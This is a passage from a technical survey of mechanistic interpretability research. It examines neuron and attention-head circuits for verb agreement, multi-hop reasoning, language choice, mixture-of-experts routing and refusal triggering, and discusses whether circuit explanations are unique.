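Earlier comparisons treated each coordinate of the MLP's output as a "neuron". With integrated gradients, circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of hidden activations to do equally well.

Suppose one neuron detects plural subjects and its output vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the later weights add these four numbers to get the logit of "have". A researcher can preserve the whole effect by keeping that one neuron in the hidden layer, but after the projection they would have to keep all four coordinates, because each carries a quarter of the effect. A real output vector is spread over thousands of coordinates, and thousands of other neurons also contribute to each one.

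The distribution of the attribution scores fits this explanation. Scores for hidden activations vary more and reach greater extremes than those for other parts of the model, so fewer of them add up to a given total. Scores for hidden activations are also distributed fairly evenly across the layers, while the high scores for MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two. Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to the hidden layer's privileged basis, a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't isolate it as the cause. They found a similar gap in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and hidden activations again gave much smaller circuits in the 9-billion-parameter version.

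With RelP, circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which had seemed worth the extra work of training a dictionary. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. The comparison somewhat favoured the autoencoders, because the researchers let the reconstruction error count as an extra component of a circuit. In the Gemma models, larger dictionaries did not make the circuits noticeably smaller.

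So this behaviour can be controlled with as few neurons as features, but that doesn't show which are easier to understand. A circuit of 200 features with clear meanings would explain more than a circuit of 200 neurons with two unrelated descriptions each, even though both would have the same faithfulness score. Neurons have a practical advantage because they are already part of the model, so there is no need to train a dictionary or account for what it leaves out.

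### What attention contributes

The 200 neurons rely on other parts of the model to produce agreement. Arora and colleagues tested each type of component separately, and they define a circuit by fixing only the unchosen components of that type at their means while the rest of the model runs normally. This implies that every attention head was still running when they tested neurons.

It could hardly have been otherwise, since only attention can carry information about "secretaries" to the position where the model predicts the verb.

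The faithfulness score excludes the logit difference that remains when all the neurons are fixed at their means, which is what attention and the token vectors produce without varying neurons. The 200 neurons therefore account for nearly all of what the MLPs contribute to agreement in these sentences, given working attention. The well-known circuit for sentences about Mary and John has the opposite limitation, because it counts only attention heads and leaves the MLPs intact.

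### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, included both neurons and attention heads in their study of subject-verb agreement. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers and 8,192 neurons per layer, using sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors". Their final circuit contains 18 neurons and one attention head, head 7 of layer 13.

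Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They are highly active on plural nouns but about as active on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns, so the researchers think of them as plural detectors. The head then transfers the information to the last word before the verb. There, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the verb forms. Some raise the score of the right form, and others work against that form.

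The researchers measured two effects. Let G be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms, which averages 3.48 in the intact model. Fixing the whole circuit at its mean activations reduces G to 0.76. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence, where the subject has the other number, changes G to −2.29, while the partner sentence itself gives −3.48. From these figures,

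necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 0.78

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 0.83

For comparison, intervening on every neuron in the same layers and positions, together with the head, gave 0.83 and 0.88. The 18 neurons therefore have nearly as much effect as a set about 6,000 times larger.

The head alone accounts for most of the effect, scoring 0.67 for necessity and 0.68 for sufficiency. The neurons may contribute more than the remaining 0.11 and 0.15, because the ten at the subject work largely through the head, and replacing the head's output also replaces what those neurons sent through it. Still, the head is the circuit's most important single component, so describing the circuit as "18 neurons" would be incomplete.

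The counts of 18 neurons for Pythia-1B and 200 for Llama also aren't directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues accepted lower scores and their sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model running normally instead of ablating it. They left the first MLP layer out of the comparison too. Fixing that layer at the subject position raised the loss on the verb by about 0.82, whereas doing the same to layer 5 hardly changed it. The model may therefore work out whether the noun is plural in the first layer, in which case the circuit explains how the model transmits and uses this information but not where it comes from. The researchers say the circuit isn't the complete mechanism.

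Within those limits, the circuit worked on sentences unlike those used to find it, which has not been shown for the 27 neurons in GPT-2 Small. Yao and colleagues found the circuit with artificial sentences of one type, then tested it on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, such as "The walls of the nave are". Necessity was 0.73 and sufficiency was 0.82. The circuit also worked across relative clauses, as in "The guard that liked the doctor", with scores between 0.76 and 0.89. It failed when they added an adverb just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The adverb means the last eight neurons have to act at a different word, so their role may depend on what kind of word that is.

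The team used a good deal of judgement in choosing the neurons, so a different team might well have chosen a slightly different set. They combined highly ranked neurons with a few picked by other methods, which gave 21 candidates, and then removed three that had little effect. The scoring method probably made little difference, because all 18 remaining neurons were among the top 35 by RelP, by a variant of RelP and by integrated gradients.

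### How the circuit became small

The model learned agreement before the sparse circuit formed. Yao and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-1B from different points in training, and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. For each copy, they ranked the neurons at the subject position and estimated how many were needed to reach 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. The table gives the counts for Pythia-1B and four of the smaller runs.

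| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, run 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M, run 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M, run 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, run 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Pythia-1B already got 99.0 per cent of the sentence pairs right at step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, and got 94.8 per cent right at the end. Over the same period, the number of subject neurons needed fell from 555 to 31, a change that testing only the model's behaviour would not have revealed.

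The decline isn't steady. Pythia-1B needed the fewest neurons at step 18,000, and in run 9 the count rose from 24 to 58 after that point. These are estimates from tests at powers of two, so small differences mean little, but this rise is probably too large to be an artefact. Run 4 is a special case because its loss increased suddenly during training. The model lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it, and only one of the 35 neurons it had relied on at step 50,000 was in the final set.

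The attention heads that mattered most also changed. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B accounted for most of the behaviour. By step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed so. To find out which head a neuron acted through, the researchers replaced the neuron's activation, then repeated this while preventing one head from responding. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Many of the neurons that first acted through layer 15 later acted through layer 13.

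These results suggest that training may produce a small set of neurons for a given behaviour, but that a behaviour being simple doesn't guarantee one. Whether a behaviour depends on 20 neurons or 500 has to be measured in each model, and even in each saved copy. Yao and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the change.

### Neurons that RelP would overlook

Both studies froze the normalisation steps when they ranked neurons, which makes it hard to find neurons that act by changing the normalisation. The clearest examples are the entropy neurons of Stolfo and colleagues, which write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they barely change any logit directly.

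Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 6 and 4. An entropy neuron activates and increases the divisor by a quarter, so the logits fall to 4.8 and 3.2. Their difference shrinks from 2 to 1.6, and if these were the only two tokens, the probability of the first would drop from 0.88 to 0.83. RelP holds the divisor constant, so in its simplified model the neuron changes neither logit and its score is zero.

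This omission matters little for agreement, since dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which verb form ranks higher. It matters much more for the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where four of Balogh's 27 neurons are entropy neurons. A search with RelP could rank them low even though they affect the loss. The later ablation test uses the unmodified model, so it would still measure their effect, but only if the researcher had included them in the set. A search for routing neurons in that layer would therefore need a second score that allows the normalisation to change.

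### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Agreement only involves choosing between two forms of a word. Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons could explain a short chain of reasoning. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers had previously found these steps in a different model, using features from a trained dictionary.

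This time there was no partner sentence, so each neuron's score was its activation multiplied by the gradient of the sum of the five highest logits. The team kept the 257 neurons that scored at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They then read the automatic descriptions, picked out 23 neurons that looked meaningful, and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to | Did steering change the answer? |
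|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | States, statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts in which a capital comes next | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | In one case, words ending in "un" | Yes |

Steering here means multiplying the activations of a whole group of neurons by a number between −4 and 4. Zero switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and a negative number reverses the sign of their activations. The model's answers changed as expected. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for instance, the model still answered with a state capital, but that of another state.

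This is better evidence than a change of answer alone, since random damage would be unlikely to change the state and still produce a state capital. But the researchers chose the multiplier for each group, and values such as 4 or −4 can produce activations that never occur on real text. A comparison with random groups from the same 257 neurons would have shown how often steering this strong changes the answer regardless of which neurons are chosen. Also, neither of the two "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas, so "cities in Texas" would be a more accurate label. The "state" neurons may be mislabelled, or other neurons may make them redundant.

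In the same study, the team tested one neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8,079 of layer 23, more systematically, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this type. For most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the state is available inside the model as an intermediate result, and this neuron helps determine whether the model goes on to name the capital. Since the neuron has the same effect for many states, it can't be where the model stores the name of any particular capital.

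Few single neurons have such a clear effect on so many prompts. Of the examples here, this neuron comes closest to routing in the causal sense. It is in layer 23, so eight later layers can respond to what it writes, whereas N2123 is in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

The team excluded 12 neurons from its circuits by hand, each from a different layer. These neurons had appeared in the traced circuits for every dataset and at many positions, and the researchers considered them uninformative because they were always active. Balogh, by contrast, builds the consensus count from similar-looking neurons, which are active on most tokens. Both choices can be reasonable, because a neuron that is always active can't explain why a model says "Austin" instead of "Sacramento", but one that is active on 75 per cent of tokens may still be informative about the other 25 per cent.

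### Neurons for the last digit of a sum

Arora and colleagues also gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contributed only when the answer ended in a certain digit. They measured how often a neuron's attribution was higher for a sum ending in that digit than for a sum ending in another. A neuron whose attribution was unrelated to the digit would score 0.5, one whose attribution was always higher for that digit would score 1, and one whose attribution was always lower would score 0.

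For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best, neuron 10,677 of layer 21, scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1. Its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists, another example of a label that doesn't describe a neuron's role in a given task.

A search through so many neurons might turn up good matches by luck. The researchers therefore repeated it for properties with no obvious use in decimal addition, such as the remainder after division by 3 or 7. The scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. They did find one neuron for odd and even sums and one for divisibility by 5, both of which depend on the last digit. Balogh's analysis of GPT-2 Small would benefit from a similar control that repeats the whole search for a pattern that ought not to exist. The addition results rely on attribution scores, which estimate when a neuron contributed but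 don't directly test what happens if it is removed.

### Small, but still too large to read

A reasonably comprehensive circuit can be a tiny fraction of a model and still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which Arora and colleagues list first among their limitations. The Dallas circuit has 257 neurons for one short question, and the explanation involving Texas and Austin is based on 9 per cent of them. When the researchers traced how the neurons in the agreement circuits affected each other, they needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80 per cent.

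They propose grouping neurons automatically and writing better descriptions, and they report that their later system makes substantial progress on both. The reader still has to trust the grouping. If 40 neurons are grouped into a box labelled "Texas", the reader can follow the diagram, but the label has to describe all 40 correctly.

### Training a model to have few connections

Another option is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI train language models built much like GPT-2 but force the vast majority of the weights to be zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few dozen connections, compared with 1,536 in GPT-2 Small.

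Listing everything that 20 neurons in GPT-2 Small respond to and affect takes about 30,000 weights. If each neuron had only 30 connections, the list would have 600, which a person could draw on a large sheet of paper. The neurons would also have less opportunity to serve many purposes at once, because a neuron with few inputs can't combine information from the whole residual stream.

After training, the researchers look for a separate circuit for each of a set of simple tasks that they designed by hand. To find each circuit, they prune the model, removing as many parts as possible while keeping those the task requires. They replace each removed part's activation with its average over the training text, a form of mean ablation. The remaining parts form a circuit in the usual sense, but its connections are as few as its parts. The circuit can therefore show what produces each neuron's activation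 and where its output goes, which a list of important neurons does not.

Sparse models take a great deal of compute to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and learn from it how such models work in general.

Findings from sparse models would apply to existing models only if ordinary, dense models do similar things in a more tangled form. The researchers regard a dense model as an approximation to a much larger sparse one, in which each part has its own function. They have tried using sparse models to explain an existing dense model, with results they describe as preliminary. A readable circuit in a sparse model suggests what to look for in GPT-2 Small, but two models can give the same answers by different means, so a researcher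 would still have to patch GPT-2 Small itself to find out whether the same steps occur there.

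## Is routing done by neurons, or by attention heads, directions and experts?

Small sets of neurons account for much of how Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-1B choose a verb form. Other decisions that researchers call routing are harder to trace to neurons. In one bilingual model, removing the highest-scoring language neurons did not change the language of the answers, but adding a single direction to the residual stream did. In another model, an attention head helps start a process whose output comes mostly from other components. Mixture-of-experts models have a component that does nothing but route, yet researchers can describe only part of its behaviour in words.

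### Two hundred neurons or one direction

A model that knows English and Chinese has to answer in one of them. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons behind this choice in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers and 350,208 neurons. They began with a direction d, the average unembedding vector of five common English words minus that of five common Chinese characters. The further the final stream points along d, the more the model favours English words over Chinese ones. They then compared English and Chinese prompts and scored each neuron by

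score = (d · w_n) × Δh_n

where w_n is the neuron's output vector and Δh_n is the difference in its activation between the two prompts. The 50 highest-scoring neurons were all in the last four layers. Setting them to zero had no effect on the choice of language. Even with 200 neurons removed, the model never answered an English prompt in Chinese.

The researchers then left the neurons alone and added a multiple of −d, which points towards Chinese, to the stream after one chosen layer, at the last token's position at every step of the answer. Doing this at layer 20 switched the answer to Chinese for 99.1 per cent of 580 English prompts. They counted a switch only if the answer had more than ten Chinese characters and was fluent and factually correct.

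The choice of layer matters a great deal. The table gives the answers to "What is the capital of France?"

| Layer where the researchers added the direction | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Meaningless repeated characters |
| 10 | Starts in English and ends in Chinese |
| 12 | Names the capital of Belgium, mostly in Chinese |
| 18 and 19 | Correct and in fluent Chinese |
| 22 and 30 | The usual English answer |

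On a larger set of prompts, the method worked between layers 9 and 22 and never from layer 24 onwards. If the direction only raised the scores of Chinese words, it should work in the last layers too, so it probably acts by changing what later layers do. However, adding the same amount of the direction may also have less effect in late layers, where the residual stream tends to have a larger norm.

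Neurons and directions are harder to separate than these results suggest. The score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output words, so it favours neurons in the last layers, where the model has already chosen the language. A neuron in layer 15 that influenced the language through later attention heads could score zero. The ablation shows that the model can do without these 200 neurons, but other neurons may still help choose the language. Liu and colleagues attribute the choice to attention, but they did not alter any attention heads in the language experiment. A direction in the stream can also be the sum of small contributions from thousands of neurons.

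### A ratio for predicting when neurons matter

Liu and colleagues propose the FFN/Skip ratio, a quick measurement that should let researchers judge whether ablating neurons is worth trying. FFN, for feed-forward network, is another name for the MLP, and "skip" refers to the stream that bypasses it.

ratio = |d · MLP(x)| / |d · r|

Here MLP(x) is the output of the last layer's MLP and r is the stream entering that layer. If r has a component of 10 along d and the MLP adds 2, the ratio is 0.2. The researchers found that ablating neurons tended to work when the ratio was above 0.3 and not when it was below 0.2. A low ratio means the decision is mostly in the stream before the last layer begins. The decision could still have come from MLPs rather than attention, because r includes the output of every earlier MLP.

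The researchers also use the ratio to predict where adding a direction will work. They give three conditions: the ratio is between 0.3 and 1.1, the model was trained in both languages, and it represents language linearly, so that one direction can capture it. The method worked on 3 of the 19 models they tested.

| Models | Number | Switched to fluent Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual, ratio from 0.3 to 1.1 | 4 | 3 |
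| Bilingual, ratio above 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bilingual, ratio below 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Not bilingual | 6 | 0 |

Among the bilingual models, three out of four succeeded in one group and none out of nine in the other, which is a striking difference. But the researchers acknowledge that they drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing these models' results, and all three successes belong to the Qwen family. The linearity condition could explain the fourth model's failure, but the paper's list of the 19 models includes no separate measurement of linearity.

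The paper also gives two different ratios for Qwen3-4B, its main example and most successful model, and whichever is right, one of the two rules fails. The ratio is 0.20 for language in a comparison of different behaviours, and 0.57 in the list of 19 models. If 0.20 is right, the model falls outside the range in which adding a direction is supposed to work. If 0.57 is right, the ratio alone would have predicted that ablating neurons would work, and it didn't.

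### Triggers and carriers

A score based on direct contributions can miss attention heads as well as neurons. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examines the step in Qwen3-8B between recognising a politically sensitive topic and declining to answer. The study compares 120 sensitive prompts with 120 matched ordinary ones. Frank singles out head 17 of layer 17 from the model's 1,152 attention heads.

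This head ranks only 292nd by direct contribution to the output and supplies less than 1 per cent of the total. Frank swapped its activations between the two prompts of each pair and measured the effect on the loss for a fixed continuation. Giving the head its activation from the ordinary prompt while the model processed the sensitive one closed 1.13 per cent of the gap between the prompts (the head's necessity). The reverse swap reproduced 0.34 per cent of the gap (the head's sufficiency). When Frank removed the head, the direct contributions of five of six later heads fell.

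Frank concludes that the head is a trigger, which changes what later components write, rather than a carrier, which writes the signal that directly changes the output. Suppose head T adds 0.1 to a logit, and three later heads each add 1, but only if T is active. T's direct contribution is 0.1 out of 3.1, or about 3 per cent, the smallest of the four, but removing T eliminates the entire 3.1. A researcher who kept only the heads with the largest direct contributions would discard T, even though the others depend on it.

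The real head is much less decisive than T. The exchange closed only 1.13 per cent of the gap, and that figure includes the head's influence through later heads, which were free to respond. The effect is unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of sign produced a combined score as high. But Frank ran this test on only ten heads, chosen by an earlier screen, so stronger triggers may exist among the other 1,142. MLPs also supply about 23 per cent of the direct contribution. Calling this head a "trigger" describes how it acts but implies more control than Frank measured.

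Neurons can be triggers too. Neuron 3,594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium is one, but N2123 can't be, because it is in the last layer.

A decision can also depend on neurons and heads together. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention over a long stretch of text. Their combined output is close to a weighted average of the surrounding words. Neuron 704 in the same layer responds to this average. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "London" raise its input, while "color", "center" and "Texas" lower it, so the neuron uses the heads' output to distinguish Commonwealth from American English.

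### The router in a mixture-of-experts model

In a mixture-of-experts model, nobody has to search for the component that routes. The router is a matrix W_r with one row for each expert. It multiplies the token's vector x to get a score for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

s = W_r · x

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

output = Σ g_i · E_i(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

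E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The example below has four experts, uses the top two, and shortens x to two numbers.

| Expert | Row of W_r | Score for x = (2, 1) | Weight | Score for x = (−1, 2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | −1 | 0.01 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.27 |
| C | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 | −5 | 0.00 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.72 |

For the first token, experts A and B run, and the layer's output is 0.64 · E_A(x) + 0.24 · E_B(x). For the second, D and B run. Some models rescale the two weights to add up to 1.

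Anyone with W_r and x can compute the choice exactly, without ablation or patching. This fully explains which experts run, but not why x is (2, 1) for this token. In a real model, x has hundreds or thousands of entries and depends on everything the earlier layers computed.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, make the point mathematically. For any two token vectors x and y,

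|W_r · x − W_r · y| ≤ ‖W_r‖ · |x − y|

where ‖W_r‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. Tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores. The reverse doesn't hold. In the example, (4, 2) leads to the same two experts as (2, 1), although the vectors are far apart. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that similar vectors are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts, but their measurements on five models support only sufficiency. Tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar scores. Explaining a router therefore means explaining the residual stream, which is the same problem that researchers face in GPT-2 Small.

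### What routers respond to

The current word alone doesn't determine which experts are chosen, because context also changes the router's input, x. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the experts used for the token "bank" after "muddy river" and after "the central" in a model with 8,192 experts. It reports that, in the first routing step, 86 per cent of the experts used in either context were used in only one. The overlap may be larger than this suggests, since two sets of four experts with one in common would give the same figure. One pair of phrases is also too little evidence for the paper's claim that routing follows meaning. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The experts used for "apple" in everyday text and in code overlapped considerably in the first layer and less in later layers.

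The subject of a text also doesn't determine which experts a model uses. Wang and colleagues recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition problems. Solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. Texts on different subjects can also use nearly the same experts, as a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon did in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b. Their use of experts diverged only once the model began generating its answer to the question. A study that records the router's choices on prompts alone could therefore miss most of what the router does.

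Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, offer the best explanation so far of what an expert's tokens have in common. They found that the tokens usually belong to several unrelated groups. For each expert in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, they identified the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if the features were random. The average was 11.3. One expert responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

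They give two possible reasons for this. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, much as features can share a neuron in superposition. Second, developers commonly train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router must divide each subject among many experts. A token may then go to an expert partly because of the even spread required in training, and a description of the token would not include that reason.

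Lasy and colleagues also tested how much of the routing a person could understand from a description. One language model wrote a description of each expert from its features, and another used it to judge whether highlighted words in new passages would go to that expert. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the descriptions scored 0.49. A list of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. The descriptions did better than both baselines but still fall far short of explaining the router, even though its equation is known exactly. Their quality also depends on how good the autoencoder is, because they are based on the features it finds.

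Another option is to build a router that is easier to interpret. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) gives each expert an anchor vector and routes each token by the angle between its vector and the anchors. In one example sentence, "film" went to an expert for words about cinema and "December" to one for months. The paper argues that these choices are traceable, unlike those of an ordinary router. The advantage seems modest, since an ordinary router also compares each token with one vector per expert. In both designs, someone still has to work out what each vector represents, and the paper bases its labels on each expert's top tokens.

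### Experts that a model can't do without

A few experts matter far more than the rest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by skipping them whenever the router chose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three random experts raised it only to 8.71, and removing three random experts from the same layers left it at 8.70. In the model's reasoning mode, removing the original three cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 88 to 1.4 per cent, and the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

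These experts are in layers 1, 2 and 3. On the first token of a text, they write extremely large values into the residual stream, which persist through nearly all later layers. Idle heads attend to the first token because of those values. After Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the first token lost about 90 per cent of the attention it had received, so heads throughout the model began to mix in information they would normally leave out.

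The three experts look like the most important parts of the model in the removal test because they maintain a condition that almost every later layer depends on, so removing them damages everything at once. Some of that damage may also be spoofing. The experts don't decide what kind of processing a token gets. If they did, different experts should have stood out on different kinds of text, but the same three stood out on encyclopedia text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, both before and after the developers trained the base model to follow instructions.

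## Could a different set of units explain the same behaviour?

Even if the 27 neurons in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small passed every remaining test, another 27 neurons, or a set of directions or attention heads, might pass too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of candidate explanations.

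### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The researchers' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They enumerated every subnetwork that links the inputs to the output and ran each one with everything else deleted. Of these subnetworks, 85 still got every answer right.

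They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by splitting its activations into a low range that stands for 0 and a high range that stands for 1. A reading was valid only if the gates feeding into each neuron determined that neuron's value. The circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

This can happen in a network with two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 0.5), whose output is 3p − 4q.

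| Inputs a, b | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If p counts as "on" at 1 or above and q at 1.5 or above, p is OR and q is AND. If the thresholds are instead 2 for p and 0.5 for q, p is AND and q is OR. Both readings give the right answers, because XOR means "OR and not AND".

Patching can tell these two apart. When we run the input (0, 0) but give p its value from (0, 1), leaving q unchanged, the output rises from 0 to 3. We should expect this if p is OR, because the patch switches it on. If p were AND, its new value would still count as "off" and the output should have stayed at 0.

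In the XOR network, however, the patching results fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate steps. They required every patch to change the output exactly as the formula predicts. They found 159 assignments of steps to neurons that passed, including some for each formula.

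When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the search that starts from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. For the search that starts from formulas, it rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

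These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A working subnetwork often still works with an idle connection added, and each version counts separately. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so different mechanisms can easily agree on all of them. Even so, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Is it a problem if several accounts work?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that it may not matter which account is true if every valid one predicts what the model does and helps people control it. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

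This is convincing only as far as the accounts agree. The two readings of p and q agree on all four inputs, but someone who edited p based on the wrong reading would get an unexpected result. Rival accounts are harmless for a given purpose if they make the same predictions about the inputs and interventions that matter for it, but someone has to check that they do.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must cover all the states of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Balogh's account of layer 11 does not yet meet this standard for the remaining neurons.

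Recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits that barely overlap but each perform the same task faithfully. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that explanations are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) is the closest to the case of named neurons, since it tests every subset of a group of neurons in models from three families. It found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the same holds for ordinary text, the exception neurons probably have alternatives too, because Balogh's April preprint associates them with uncertain predictions.

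A different difficulty is that a single task may involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks and finds that fewer than half of the circuits remain faithful when moved from one variant to another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but that the neurons in them vary from one example to the next. It concludes that single neurons are too fine-grained to characterise a task in general.

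Layer 11 already has a rival account in the eight-neuron program from Balogh's March preprint.

### When the map does the work

The number of possible explanations also depends on how freely a researcher may match a network to an algorithm. Causal abstraction requires patches to have the effects that the algorithm predicts, but the patched part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. A researcher can first transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, then swap some of the transformed coordinates and transform the result back. These coordinates are neurons if the map leaves the activations unchanged, directions if it is a rotation, and can be almost any function of the activations if it is a neural network.

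Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable and that no two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer. It also assumes that each possible answer can be reached from some hidden state in every layer, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

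If a hidden state is unique to one input, it identifies that input. A sufficiently complex map can use it to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The network's answers then match the algorithm's perfectly, but the map has computed them.

Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the Mary and John task and an algorithm whose single intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a complex map, the outputs after patching matched the algorithm's predictions almost perfectly throughout the training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, even at the start, when its weights were random. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The method also matched the algorithm to smaller models that never learned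 the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the result informative again. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance. Even then, they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so part of the match may come from the map rather than the model. Testing the map on new kinds of input is a further safeguard. The match was poor when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data.

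### Whole neurons as a restriction

Patching whole neurons is stricter still, because the researcher can choose which neurons to patch but can't mix them. Specifying 27 of 3,072 neurons takes about 220 bits, while specifying an arbitrary 27-dimensional subspace of the same layer means setting about 82,000 continuous numbers. If patching whole neurons changes the output as an algorithm predicts, no complicated map could have worked out the answer. This is a good argument for named neurons, and it holds even if the neurons are hard to label.

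The restriction also has a drawback, because an account in terms of neurons will miss information that a model stores in directions that cut across them. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. In those networks, patching neurons generally gave the worst results of the three kinds of map. The restriction doesn't guarantee a unique account either, since the 159 assignments in the XOR network also used whole neurons.

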